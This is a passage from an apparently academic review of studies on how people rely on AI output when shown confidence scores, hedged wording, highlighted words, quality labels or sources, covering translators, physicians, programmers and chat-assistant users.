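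For each question, participants saw an AI's answer and its confidence score. The questions rested on made-up premises, so nobody could know the answers. Participants judged whether the AI was right, bet up to ten cents on their judgment, and then found out whether they had won. A control group always saw scores that were usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Other participants saw ten answers with scores like these, then five with misleading scores (70% to 100% for wrong answers or 10% to 40% for right ones), then 45 more like the first ten.

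The control group bet about 7 cents on average, and people who had seen five confident errors bet about 5. Right answers with low scores reduced bets much less, but they reduced earnings on later questions almost as much. The control group gained 5.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 after confident errors and 4.2 after right answers with low scores. Developers who watched only for lost trust would underestimate the harm done by scores that are too low.

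One confident error had no statistically detectable effect on people's bets. Three errors lowered bets by 0.8 cents and five by 1.4 cents, but seven or nine lowered them no further. Earnings still fell, from 4.0 cents per question after five errors to 3.7 after seven and 2.9 after nine. When the AI made confident errors only in maths or only in trivia, people bet less on both subjects, although the drop was larger for the subject with the errors.

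Li and Steyvers' learning model could explain the initial drop. The more someone expects an answer to be right, the larger the prediction error when it turns out to be wrong. With the average starting values and the overconfident group's learning rate, a wrong answer scored at 90% lowers baseline trust by 0.41, compared with 0.23 for one scored at 30%. High-confidence errors would therefore lower trust more than low-confidence ones even if people had no special dislike of machines.

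But the bets did not recover once the scores became informative again, although trust should recover under this rule. After the fortieth question, people who had seen five confident errors judged the AI correctly 90% of the time, almost as often as the control group (92%), but they bet only 5.3 cents on average, compared with 6.8. They had relearned how to read the scores but were less willing to risk money on their reading. Since people could also bet that the AI was wrong, a small bet shows uncertainty about what the AI will do rather than a belief that it is usually mistaken. This uncertainty is not unreasonable, since the AI could have another bad run.

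A possible reason for the lasting caution is algorithm aversion, a term from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the paper's example, most drivers would shrug off picking a slow route themselves but might stop trusting a satnav that made the same mistake. In five studies with more than 2,300 participants, people predicted how well business students had done or how many air passengers had left each US state, then chose whether a person's forecasts (usually their own) or a statistical model's would determine their bonus.

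The model forecast better than people in every study, and in the airline task people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. But participants who had seen the model's past forecasts, and therefore its mistakes, were less likely to choose it than participants who hadn't. This happened even though 83% of those who saw both the model's and people's forecasts had seen the model do better. In the first study, confidence in the model was 3.04 on a five-point scale among participants who had seen neither set of forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's. Seeing people's larger mistakes lowered confidence in people much less.

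Before Dietvorst and colleagues' participants saw the model make mistakes, they had more confidence in it than in themselves. Similarly, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. A user may therefore over-trust an assistant at first, then distrust it after seeing a few mistakes.

People may judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a person's because they expect the machine to repeat them. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven studies that people often assume algorithms can't learn from their mistakes. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) suggests a different reason: people are used to humans making such decisions. Participants read about a college admissions officer or an algorithm that had failed to spot 16 of 30 students who would not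 graduate. When the story presented human officers as the usual choice, people rated the algorithm's failure 0.78 points more serious than the officer's on a six-point scale. When it presented algorithms as the usual choice, the gap shrank to 0.31. If habit is the cause, people should become more forgiving of AI assistants' errors as the assistants become ordinary.

Other researchers doubt that people treat machines differently at all. In several experiments, *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* found that people did not abandon an AI when they learned that it and a human forecaster had made equally large errors. On this view, people were updating their opinion of which was better, and doing so fairly sensibly. That can't fully explain the behavior of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants, many of whom rejected a model after seeing it outperform a human. But Lin, in *Revisiting the Cause of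 Algorithm Aversion*, found the opposite pattern in 221,000 insulin dosing decisions, where patients did not lose confidence in the algorithm's doses faster than in their own. The patients made these decisions repeatedly and for their own health, so this evidence deserves more weight for everyday use than a one-off choice about a bonus.

General resistance to AI is also fairly weak. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis of 440 effect sizes, reports an average effect of −0.21 standard deviations. At that size, a random person judging an AI would be less favourable than one judging the alternative only about 56% of the time.

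How obvious a mistake is may matter more to people than whether an algorithm or a human made it. Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman report four experiments in *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, one of them with a large language model on a reasoning task. They call a mistake blatant if even people with little expertise confidently recognise it. Blatant mistakes put people off algorithms more than equally large mistakes that were harder to spot, and the effect was much the same for human advisers.

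In Dhuliawala and colleagues' game, players were shown every error, so each one could lower their trust in the AI. Users of an assistant mainly notice obvious errors. If the ibuprofen answer gives a wrong but plausible daily dose, the reader won't notice and will go on trusting the assistant. If it misstates something the reader knows, such as which brand of painkiller contains ibuprofen, they may dismiss the whole answer, including its correct warning about bleeding.

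## When people accept, repair or discard generated output

Someone who gets a yes-or-no prediction can only accept or reject it. Generated text, translations and code can be partly right, so the user can also check the output and repair whatever is wrong. A low score therefore means something different for generated output. If a yes-or-no prediction has a 40% chance of being right, the opposite answer is the better bet, but when a two-page report has a 40% chance of containing no errors, nearly all of it may still be usable.

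### What each choice costs

Suppose an assistant drafts a summary of a contract and gives a score for the chance that the whole draft is right. Writing the summary from scratch would take 30 minutes. Checking the draft takes 10 minutes, and repairing a local fault, such as a wrong date, takes another 15. If someone acts on an error they didn't notice, dealing with the consequences takes 200 minutes. For simplicity, assume that the score is calibrated, that checking finds every fault, and that a summary written from scratch has none.

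If p is the chance that the draft is entirely right, the average costs in minutes are:

- 200 × (1 − p) for accepting it unchecked
- 10 + 15 × (1 − p) for checking and repairing it, if any fault is local
- 10 + 30 × (1 − p) for checking it and starting again when there is a fault, if any fault ruins the whole draft
- 30 for discarding it unread

| Chance that the draft is entirely right | Accept unchecked | Check, local faults | Check, faults that mean a rewrite | Discard |
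|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 4 | 10.3 | 10.6 | 30 |
| 85% | 30 | 12.3 | 14.5 | 30 |
| 40% | 120 | 19 | 28 | 30 |
| 30% | 140 | 20.5 | 31 | 30 |

If the draft has a 40% chance of being right and any faults are local, checking and repairing it takes 19 minutes on average, 11 minutes less than the 30 needed to replace it. Discarding it never saves time when faults are local, because even a draft that certainly contains one takes only 25 minutes to check and repair. If every fault means a full rewrite, discarding saves time only when the draft has less than one chance in three of being right. For either kind of fault, accepting the draft unchecked is worthwhile only when its chance of being right is above about 95%.

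The user should check a 30% draft if its faults are likely to be local and discard it if they are likely to ruin it, but the score is the same in both cases. The best choice also depends on how well the user can check. If they miss one fault in ten, checking and repairing the 40% draft takes about 30 minutes on average, as long as starting again. The person with the sore knee, though, might be able to check the painkiller dose in a minute by reading the packet, so they would have little reason to discard the whole answer because of a low score.

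### Translators and a label for every sentence

Many professional translators correct machine translations, a task called post-editing. They decide many times a day whether to accept a sentence, fix it or translate it from scratch. Quality estimation programs predict how good a machine translation is without a correct version to compare it with. A translator who sees one label per sentence from such a program is in much the same position as a reader who sees one confidence score per answer, although the label usually rates quality rather than the chance that everything is right.

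*MT Quality Estimation for Computer-assisted Translation* (Turchi, Negri and Federico, 2015) tested labels meant to help translators decide whether to repair a machine translation or rewrite it. A green flag meant that correcting the machine's suggestion would probably be faster than translating from scratch, and a red flag meant the opposite. Four professional translators translated an English computer manual into Italian. The researchers trained a separate program to choose the flags for each translator, using that person's corrections to earlier parts of the manual. Each translator then saw coloured flags on half of 847 new segments, most of them roughly a sentence long, and uninformative grey flags on the other half. The coloured flags were right about 80% of the time.

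Translators averaged 8.1 seconds per word with coloured flags and 9.6 with grey ones, but this difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.33), partly because some segments took extremely long. The researchers therefore also compared times for the same segment with and without a coloured flag, after adjusting for each translator's usual speed. The coloured version was faster in 51.7% of comparisons, which is statistically significant but barely above 50%. The benefit was clearest for segments of 6 to 20 words that needed a moderate amount of correction, where the flags saved about 0.7 seconds per word. Even with every wrongly flagged segment excluded, the coloured version was faster in at most about 56% of comparisons.

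Green flags might have tempted translators to leave errors alone, so Turchi and colleagues compared how much people changed. Translators changed about 24% of the words with either kind of flag, which gave no sign of over-reliance. But this average combines green and red flags, so fewer changes under green could have offset more changes under red.

*Introducing Quality Estimation to Machine Translation Post-editing Workflow* (Liu, Dai and Li, 2025) reports a larger time saving. In the study, 31 student translators corrected Chinese translations of short English news texts, first without quality information and then, a week later, with a grade of A, B or C beside each sentence. The students took 1.27 seconds per word without grades and 0.95 with them, a saving of 25%.

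Since the task with grades always came second, practice may explain some or all of this saving. The researchers chose texts of similar difficulty for the two tasks, but they didn't have half the students start with grades, which would have separated the effect of the grades from that of practice. They measured only time, so the students may have worked faster by leaving more errors in. Human raters considered only one sentence's translation in the experiment poor, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about when people discard output.

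Twelve of the students gave interviews. Eight thought the grades improved the quality of their work, and four of these also thought they worked faster. Some had checked the grade after editing to see whether they had missed an error. Two said the grades made no difference because they were confident in their own judgement. One said the grades slowed her down because she considered them inaccurate and didn't trust them. A bad grade can therefore slow a translator down even when she rejects it, since she still has to read it and decide that it is wrong.

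Other results with professionals conflict. *Questing for Quality Estimation* (Parra Escartín, Béchara and Orăsan, 2017) found that accurate quality information made post-editing more efficient. *The Impact of MT Quality Estimation on Post-Editing Effort* (Teixeira and O'Brien, 2017) found no significant effect on 20 translators, even when the scores were accurate.

One likely reason for such small and inconsistent effects is that translators read both languages. They have to read each sentence anyway and can usually judge its quality as they do, so a label saves them very little effort.

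Even an accurate quality score may be a poor estimate of how long a repair will take. In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021) found that more than 30 professional translators made fewer changes to the output of better translation systems, but the time they needed was not related to system quality in a straightforward way. For example, researching one wrong term can take longer than smoothing out five clumsy phrases.

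Companies can use the same estimates without showing them to translators. According to *QE4PE* (2025), the translation industry widely uses them to sort machine translations by how much human attention they need.

### Physicians who can't read the translation

People who can't read a translation have more to gain from a quality label and are less able to notice when the label is wrong. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) asked 65 physicians who knew no Chinese whether they would give a patient Google's Chinese translation of emergency department discharge instructions. The physicians first judged 28 sentences with no help. Then 30 physicians judged the same sentences with a quality label, and the other 35 judged them with a backtranslation (the Chinese text translated back into English by the same system).

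Each translation was labeled as consistent with the original, retaining most of its meaning, or preserving only some of it. Bilingual physicians had judged 15 of the translations adequate and 13 inadequate. Ten of the adequate translations had the top label, but so did four of the inadequate ones.

Labels improved the physicians' decisions overall. The researchers added points for right decisions and subtracted points for wrong ones, in proportion to the physician's confidence. The average score, with a maximum of 100, rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with labels but hardly changed with backtranslation, from 7.9 to 8.6.

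But physicians with labels missed far more of the dangerous errors than those with backtranslations. When instructions for taking two antibiotics were translated inadequately and the risk was high, only 53% of physicians with labels withheld the translation, compared with 94% of those with backtranslations. The worst translation, about epilepsy drugs, was potentially life-threatening and had the lowest label, yet 20% of physicians with labels would still have given it to the patient, compared with 3% of those with backtranslations.

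The antibiotic translation had the middle label, "retains most of the meaning". This may well have been true, since a translation can keep nearly everything and still get the instructions for a drug wrong. The patient's safety depends on which part of the meaning was lost, and a label for the whole sentence only rates how much survived. Of the nine translations that posed at least a moderate risk, two had the top label and five had the middle one.

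Physicians did better on adequate translations when they had labels, while backtranslation helped more with inadequate ones. A backtranslation can make a good translation look bad because the second translation adds errors, and this may have led physicians to withhold sentences that patients could have used. Withholding them has a downside too, since patients often forget what an interpreter told them. But the overall measure gives withholding a good sentence the same weight as passing on a wrong drug instruction. If passing on the wrong instruction is much worse, as in the example with 200 minutes, backtranslation may be the better choice despite its lower average.

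Mehandru and colleagues deliberately chose error-prone sentences, so results in everyday use would look different. Nine of their 28 translations posed a moderate or greater risk. In an earlier study they cite, 8% of sentences translated into Chinese contained errors that risked significant harm.

The physicians preferred the label, rating their confidence in using it in clinical work at 2.6 out of 5, compared with 1.6 for backtranslation. When asked what they wanted, they chose a simple indication of whether the translation was correct, an explanation of where the errors were, and categories of error relevant to medicine.

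In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) asked 73 English speakers who knew little Spanish to decide whether a translated sentence of COVID-19 guidance was safe to share with a neighbour or needed review by someone bilingual. Participants could therefore ask for a check instead of discarding the translation. They decided once without help and once with one of four kinds of help. None of the four was a single score, but the closest was a language model's short written assessment of the translation's overall quality.

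| Kind of help | Right decisions | Changed from right to wrong | Kept a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written assessment | 69% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Backtranslation | 72% | 7.2% | 21.1% |
| Questions answered from both texts | 77% | 7.8% | 15.3% |

The third kind of help listed questions about the original sentence, each answered once from the original and once from the backtranslation, so participants could see where the two disagreed. The fourth kind, which highlighted likely errors, did worst, at 65%. The written assessment led people to abandon correct decisions almost twice as often as backtranslation did, yet participants rated both equally helpful (4.39 out of 5). People may therefore follow an overall verdict too readily when they cannot see what it is based on.

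### A score for a block of code

Programmers can usually read and test generated code, so they are closer to the translators than to the physicians. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools*, showed 12 developers mock-ups of a coding assistant. One gave a number for the model's confidence in a whole suggested solution, and another showed how familiar the model was with the kind of code in the file.

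Developers saw some use in both but had doubts about the number. One didn't mind a score of 20%, because "maybe I have to tweak five lines, it's still a win". In the contract example, repairing a draft with a 20% chance of being right is the right decision if the faults are local, because checking and repairing it then takes 22 minutes. Another developer would choose a lower-scored solution if it suited their needs better. A third thought that people might accept a high-scored suggestion without thinking, or reject a valid one that scored low because the model was unfamiliar with that kind of code.

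A single confidence score is even harder to use for longer code. If a program has 50 functions and each independently has a 98% chance of being right, the whole program has only a 36% chance of being right, although 49 of the functions will work on average. Discarding the program because of its score would waste a lot of good code, but accepting it unchecked would probably let in a bug.

But checking code isn't always quick. In a separate set of interviews with 17 developers, one told Wang and colleagues about spending half an hour finding a single extra bracket in a long suggestion. If a check takes as long as writing from scratch, a user who can't tolerate unnoticed errors has no reason to read the suggestion. Another interviewee found the assistant's longer suggestions unhelpful early on and decided to stop reading them. Most experiments can't detect this kind of under-reliance because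 they show participants every output and ask for a decision.

These are opinions and recollections, all from 2022, when coding assistants were new. The mock-ups were slides rather than working software, so Wang and colleagues couldn't measure whether a whole-solution score saved developers time or reduced bugs.

### Frustration and false alarms

A low score on a good output may annoy people as well as mislead them. Researchers tested this in a large controlled study of two applications that responded to their surroundings, one using location and the other sound. Showing users how the application worked helped when its certainty was high, but did harm when the application behaved appropriately while displaying low certainty. Someone who reads a good answer with a low score under it is in the same position. However, the applications weren't chat assistants, and a poor impression of an application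 doesn't show that people stopped using it.

Even a perfectly calibrated score will produce many unnecessary warnings. In the contract example, a draft scored at 90% is worth checking, because checking and repairing it takes 11.5 minutes on average, while accepting it unchecked loses an average of 20. But someone who checks ten of these drafts will spend 100 minutes to find one error, and the other nine checks will probably seem to them like a waste.

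People could respond to this in two ways. Some may stop checking, which is over-reliance and adds an average of 8.5 minutes per draft. Others may decide that an assistant which needs so much checking isn't worth using, which is the disuse that Parasuraman and Riley associate with false alarms. Averaging the two groups together could show no change in reliance.

A developer might avoid low scores by having the assistant decline to answer when its confidence falls below a threshold. The user then has to start from scratch. If the assistant declines to produce the 40% draft with local faults, the user spends 30 minutes instead of 19.

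Biswas and Lin used a language model to classify users' next messages in 489,283 exchanges with chat assistants, which users had shared publicly or agreed to share with researchers. In about three-quarters of the exchanges, the user was responding to something checkable. In 71% of those, the user carried on without visibly questioning the answer. In the other 29%, the user asked for evidence or confirmation ("checking") or disputed the answer ("challenging").

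People scrutinized answers that expressed uncertainty only slightly more than other answers. After adjusting for topic, model and other differences, the ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher for uncertain answers, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher. In conversations that began with a request for technical help, people checked uncertain answers more but challenged them less, which suggests that hedging there may lead people to ask questions rather than argue.

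People were more likely to check or challenge an answer, relative to accepting it, when it included a refusal. The ratio of checking to accepting was 1.8 times as high, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 2.1 times as high (2.9 times in conversations that began as a search for information). These associations don't establish that refusals caused the difference, because people may also make more contentious requests in the conversations where assistants refuse.

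One question or objection didn't usually lead to more. Users were 25 percentage points more likely to question an answer if they had questioned the previous one, but mostly because some conversations contained more questioning throughout. When Biswas and Lin compared exchanges within the same conversation, the difference ranged from slightly negative to about 8 points, depending on the method and the length of the conversations.

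Biswas and Lin could only study answers that got a reply, so their data exclude users who left without replying, whether annoyed or satisfied. Users who continued may also have checked the answer elsewhere or discarded it without saying so. The answers contained hedges and refusals, not confidence scores.

The experiments leave the same gap, because none of them gave people an assistant with frequent low scores, let them stop using it whenever they liked, and counted how many did. Turchi and colleagues and Liu and colleagues measured how long corrections took, but didn't report how often translators deleted a suggestion because of its label. Mehandru and colleagues counted withheld translations but didn't ask whether the labels were frustrating. Ki and colleagues came closest by asking about mental burden, which averaged between 4.0 and 4.9 on a seven-point scale, but none of their participants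 saw a single confidence score. In Li and colleagues' city-naming experiment, people who saw lower scores used the AI's answers less, but they had to finish all 30 tasks with the same AI.

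## One score compared with marked words, hedged wording and sources

A developer who can estimate how likely an answer is to be wrong has alternatives to printing a single score under it. In the ibuprofen answer, the assistant could shade the doubtful words, begin with "I'm not sure, but", leave out the claims most likely to be false, or link to its sources. Any of these might change how much people rely on the answer without helping them tell whether it is right.

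Subtracting the share of wrong AI answers that people agree with from the share of right ones they agree with separates the two effects. Someone who agrees with 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones has a gap of 30 points. A warning that lowers both shares by ten points makes that person more cautious but leaves the gap at 30. If half the AI's answers are right and every question is yes-or-no, a person's accuracy is 50% plus half the gap, so decisions improve only if the gap widens.

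### Three levels of detail

Villavicencio and colleagues made the most direct comparison of a single score with finer ones. Their 192 participants lived in the US, had used language models before and did not have medical jobs. Nearly all had a degree. Each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that a quick search would rarely settle. For each question, they saw an answer GPT-4o mini had written in advance, and half of these answers were wrong. Before deciding, they could open the links in the answer or use a Google search panel.

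Everyone read the same text, but the researchers assigned 48 people to each of four displays:

- no information about uncertainty
- a single score, shown as a bar, for the model's stated uncertainty about the whole answer
- step scores, in a diagram that linked the main claim to the arguments for and against it and gave each its own score
- shaded words, with a darker red for words to which the model had given a lower probability

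| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Gap (points) | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 | 4.25 |
| Single score | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 | 4.09 |
| Step scores | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 | 3.96 |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 | 4.16 |

The single score made no statistically significant difference to agreement (66%, compared with 67% when people saw no uncertainty) or to accuracy (62%, compared with 66%). The gap was narrowest with the single score, but this could be due to chance. The score made people less confident in their own answers. Since they were right only about two times in three, a little less confidence may have been appropriate, but it didn't lead them to catch more errors.

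The score may have affected which answers people checked. Those who saw it reported searching the internet for 40% of the right answers and 51% of the wrong ones. One said a score of about 50% made them "really dig" for evidence. But checking didn't always help. Another participant reported checking everything carefully and feeling very confident, yet got only half the questions right, the same as guessing.

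Shading words raised agreement from 67% to 73%, with increases of about six points for both right and wrong answers. The display therefore increased reliance without making it more selective, and accuracy was 65%. Villavicencio and colleagues call this effect local reassurance. Most words in a fluent sentence have a high probability, so a false sentence may have little shading, and a reader could take the unshaded words as approved. Some participants used the shading to decide what to check, while others called it "visual noise".

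Step scores mainly changed how people checked. They opened a link on 32% of questions, down from 56%, and searched the web on 25%, down from 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated studying the diagram as a substitute for checking elsewhere. Accuracy hardly changed, but these questions were hard to settle by searching. Skipping a search would hurt accuracy more on questions that a search could answer.

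The experiment can't isolate the effect of detail, because each display also had its own scoring method. The single score and the step scores came from asking the model, while the shading came from its token probabilities. A bar, a diagram and a page of red words also differ in much more than their level of detail. Villavicencio and colleagues defend the different scoring methods by arguing that each level of detail needs its own in practice. They didn't calibrate the scores, and better-calibrated ones might have had different effects.

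The rise in agreement when words were shaded also needs to be replicated. The researchers compared three displays with the baseline on ten outcomes per question. Of those 30 comparisons, one or two would probably reach statistical significance even if no display had any effect.

### Marks that help and marks that don't

Marked words have worked better for programmers, but only when the marks showed where edits were likely. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) studied 30 programmers working with AI code completions. Marking the tokens the model considered least probable was no better than marking nothing. When a separate model predicted which tokens programmers were most likely to edit, marking those tokens led to faster work and more targeted edits.

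This may explain why shading didn't help people answer medical questions, since the shading was also based on token probabilities, which are only loosely related to truth. The programmers could also act on a mark by changing the code, whereas the people answering medical questions could only say yes or no.

*Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) reports that Vasconcelos and colleagues' participants disliked a single score for the whole output and found it hard to interpret and unhelpful for locating errors. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) reports that marked words also puzzled some of these participants, who didn't see "why the AI was highlighting its own mistakes".

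Do and colleagues compared ways of marking parts of an answer and did not test whole-answer scores. They wrote an answer about Beyoncé's film roles that was about half wrong and showed it to 104 IBM employees beside a reliable source text. Participants rated the plain answer first, then versions that coloured everything from red (contradicts the source) to green (matches it), coloured only the doubtful parts, or added numerical scores. Each version came in two forms, one marking phrases and the other single terms.

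All six versions raised trust in the system, from 2.63 on a seven-point scale to between 3.21 and 3.62. The answer was half wrong, but the ratings stayed below the midpoint, and a system that points out its own errors arguably deserves more trust than one that doesn't. The plain version always came first, so the order could explain some of the rise.

Do and colleagues also argue that the colours calibrated trust. People who had initially thought the answer accurate trusted the system less after seeing the colours, while those who had thought it inaccurate trusted it more. But people grouped by a high or low first rating tend to give later ratings closer to the average anyway. Only 17 of the 104 people had initially thought the answer accurate.

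In a second experiment, another 104 employees rated answers to a medical question or a question about human resources. The most popular design coloured every phrase. Participants rated answers with a number on each term as harder to check than plain answers, scoring them 3.57 for ease compared with 4.81. One participant complained that the numbers in coloured bubbles made the text difficult to read. These results are all opinions, and neither experiment measured whether people accepted fewer false statements.

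Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, measured what people checked. Their tool marks doubtful words, sentences, passages and apparent contradictions in a long answer, ranks the marks by priority, and explains what might be wrong with each and how to check it. Eighteen people, aged 18 to 26, each reviewed two long answers, one with U-Lens and one in which every sentence was labelled as having low, medium or high support. They had to choose five things to check in each answer before passing it on to an imagined teammate.

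People used an average of 1.75 of their five checks on passages without errors when they had sentence labels, but only 0.13 when they had U-Lens. With U-Lens, they also finished in 22 minutes instead of 29 and found the work less demanding. They correctly judged whether a chosen passage was accurate 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, a difference that could be due to chance. U-Lens clearly helped people find errors to investigate, but its effect on their final judgement is uncertain.

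The count of wasted checks also doesn't measure how many errors people missed in the unmarked text. Several participants worried about missing such errors, and one said that if U-Lens left a false sentence unmarked, "there is no way I would verify that sentence." Six said that following the marks could fragment their reading. The tool combined marks with rankings and explanations, so the study can't isolate the effect of the finer marks.

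### Saying "I'm not sure"

An assistant can also express doubt in its own sentences. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested this with 404 people and eight yes-or-no medical questions. Some participants had no AI but could use any other resources they liked. The rest could use the same resources and also saw answers attributed to "AI system A", which came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Half of these answers were wrong.

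For one group, half the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me that". For another, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems like". A third group saw no hedging. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedging was unrelated to whether an answer was right.

| What people saw | Same answer as the AI when it was right | Same answer as the AI when it was wrong | Gap (points) |
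|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedging | 88.5% | 67.0% | 21.5 |
| AI answers, half with impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 59.9% | 28.8 |
| AI answers, half with first-person hedges | 90.2% | 52.2% | 38.0 |
| No AI answers | 77.9% | 35.3% | 42.6 |

First-person hedges reduced agreement with wrong answers without reducing agreement with right ones, and overall accuracy rose from 64% to 73%. Impersonal hedges had a smaller effect on accuracy that could be due to chance. People without AI did slightly better than either group, at 74%, and took less time. They did better partly because the researchers had deliberately chosen an unreliable set of AI answers.

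Random hedges can widen the gap because they prompt people to look for better information. Participants in the first-person group said they had searched the internet themselves for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. When the AI was wrong but hadn't hedged, they were right 44% of the time, compared with 33% for the group that saw no hedging. Seeing "I'm not sure" on some answers apparently made them more careful with the rest.

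In the impersonal group, a hedge lowered people's accuracy from 95% to 83% when the AI was right and raised it from 33% to 48% when the AI was wrong. At these rates, hedging improves decisions on average only if at least 44% of the hedged answers are wrong. If an assistant hedged 100 answers and 95 of them were right, people would reject about 11 more right answers and catch less than one extra error.

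First-person hedges also lowered people's willingness to use the system, from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. One participant called the system "very non-committal". This reluctance was reasonable in the experiment, where the AI was wrong half the time, but it could lead people to underuse a more accurate assistant.

These results differ from those for Villavicencio and colleagues' single score, even though both experiments adapted questions from the same medical dataset and let people search. One likely reason is that Villavicencio and colleagues' participants were already more sceptical, so there was less over-reliance for a warning to reduce. With no uncertainty shown, they agreed with 52% of the wrong answers, about the level that Kim and colleagues' participants reached only after seeing first-person hedges. A phrase at the start of an answer is also harder to overlook than a bar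 beside it.

Hedges should be more useful if they appear mainly on answers likely to be wrong. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested this with 301 people and three models: GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. In the first experiment, participants read a model's answer with its usual explanation and estimated the chance that it was right. Their estimates had AUROCs of about 0.59 to 0.60, barely better than guessing. The models' own token probabilities, which participants couldn't see, had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78. The usual explanations therefore gave readers very little of the information contained in the probabilities.

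In the second experiment, the researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", with a long explanation, a short one or none. People's confidence followed the wording closely. It also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when people saw only the answer and the statement of confidence.

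Telling a model to sound unsure can also make it produce false reasons for doubt. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts that stick together after a collision have the same velocity. When told to express low confidence, it added that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A reader who knows little physics might reject the right answer because of this argument.

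Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the trials in which the wording happened to match the model's token probability, such as "not sure" on an answer with a low probability. In these trials, people's estimates were better calibrated than in the first experiment, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This selection simulates an assistant whose hedges reflect its probabilities, but no participant used one for a whole session.

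Even with matched wording, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They could recognise a doubtful answer better than before but didn't know enough to replace it. The same lack of knowledge kept accuracy from improving in the income-guessing experiment.

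The strength of the wording also matters. In *Confronting Verbalized Uncertainty*, Xu, Song and Lee (2025) had 156 people play a word-guessing game with help from a language model that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty. Trust, satisfaction and performance were all highest with medium uncertainty. This suggests that sounding very unsure can do harm, as can sounding very certain, but the result may not carry over to medical advice because a game has no serious consequences.

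Readers may tolerate only so many hedges in a long answer. In *LoGU*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained models to express doubt about particular facts, but limited the share of hedges to keep answers readable. To make the training examples, they split answers into claims, checked each one and rewrote false claims as admissions of ignorance, such as "I am not sure when [a person] was born." With hedges limited to 20% of claims, an answer with eight true claims could include at most two hedges, and any other false claims were dropped.

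After the training, 71% of Llama 3 8B's definite claims about people were right, up from 52%, and the number of false claims fell by about three-quarters. But the model also hedged on facts it could get right. On a second set of questions, covering 38 topics, only 48% of its hedges were about facts it got wrong when asked directly, so readers would lose many facts that the model could have given them. Yang and colleagues' main tests measured the text, not its effect on readers, so they can't show how much hedging is too much.

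### Leaving out the doubtful parts

Do and Geyer tested whether hiding doubtful content works better than marking it. For example, replacing a birth date with "I am not sure when she was born" means the reader can't rely on a wrong date. The researchers asked 148 IBM employees to imagine being journalists who were using AI-written biographies. The biographies averaged 34 facts, 43% of them false. Each participant read four and, after each one, judged whether a statement about the person was correct. They could open the person's Wikipedia page first.

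The researchers compared the original text with four altered versions. One highlighted the false parts in orange, and another highlighted the true parts in blue. A third replaced the false parts with "[..]". The fourth made the false parts vague enough to be true, for example by changing "moving to Paris in 1950" to "moving to another country in the 1950s".

| Version of the biography | Right judgements | Trust in the system (1 to 5) | Opened Wikipedia |
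|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 78% | 3.22 | 58% |
| False parts highlighted | 66% | 3.23 | 37% |
| True parts highlighted | 78% | 3.31 | 60% |
| False parts removed | 86% | 3.87 | 59% |
| False parts made vague | 90% | 3.87 | 56% |

People judged statements significantly more accurately when the false parts were removed or made vague than when they were highlighted. Do and Geyer conclude that hiding false parts in these two ways also calibrates trust better than the original text does. But compared with the original, hiding significantly raised only people's ratings of trust and of the answer's correctness, not how often they judged correctly.

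The poor result for highlighting is surprising because human annotators had labelled every fact. Someone who rejected anything highlighted in orange and accepted the rest would have been right nearly every time. Participants may not have known how far to trust the highlighting, and some may have relied on it instead of opening Wikipedia, although the drop in clicks could be due to chance. When the false parts were removed instead, the equivalent rule was to reject any statement that wasn't in the text, which may have been easier to follow.

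Higher trust was justified in this experiment because the hidden parts were false and the rest was true. Real methods for finding false claims are much less accurate. Bouchard and colleagues' filter, for example, deleted more true claims than false ones and still left some errors in. Readers of such a text would see no sign of doubt about the remaining errors, so hiding claims could increase over-trust. They would also lose true claims without the chance to accept or reject them, which resembles under-reliance, except that the developer's filter removes the claims before readers can judge them.

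Participants didn't rate the shortened biographies as significantly less complete, but they knew almost nothing about the people described and couldn't tell what was missing. The person with the sore knee would notice if the dose disappeared and could look it up. If the assistant instead wrote "take a moderate amount", the sentence would be true but of little use. Do and Geyer accept that medical decisions may need precise details, and suggest letting readers reveal hidden text by hovering over it.

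### Showing where an answer comes from

A source, unlike the other signals, gives the reader something to check the answer against. Warren and colleagues' fact-checkers may have used sources this way to tell right verdicts from wrong ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when these came with sources.

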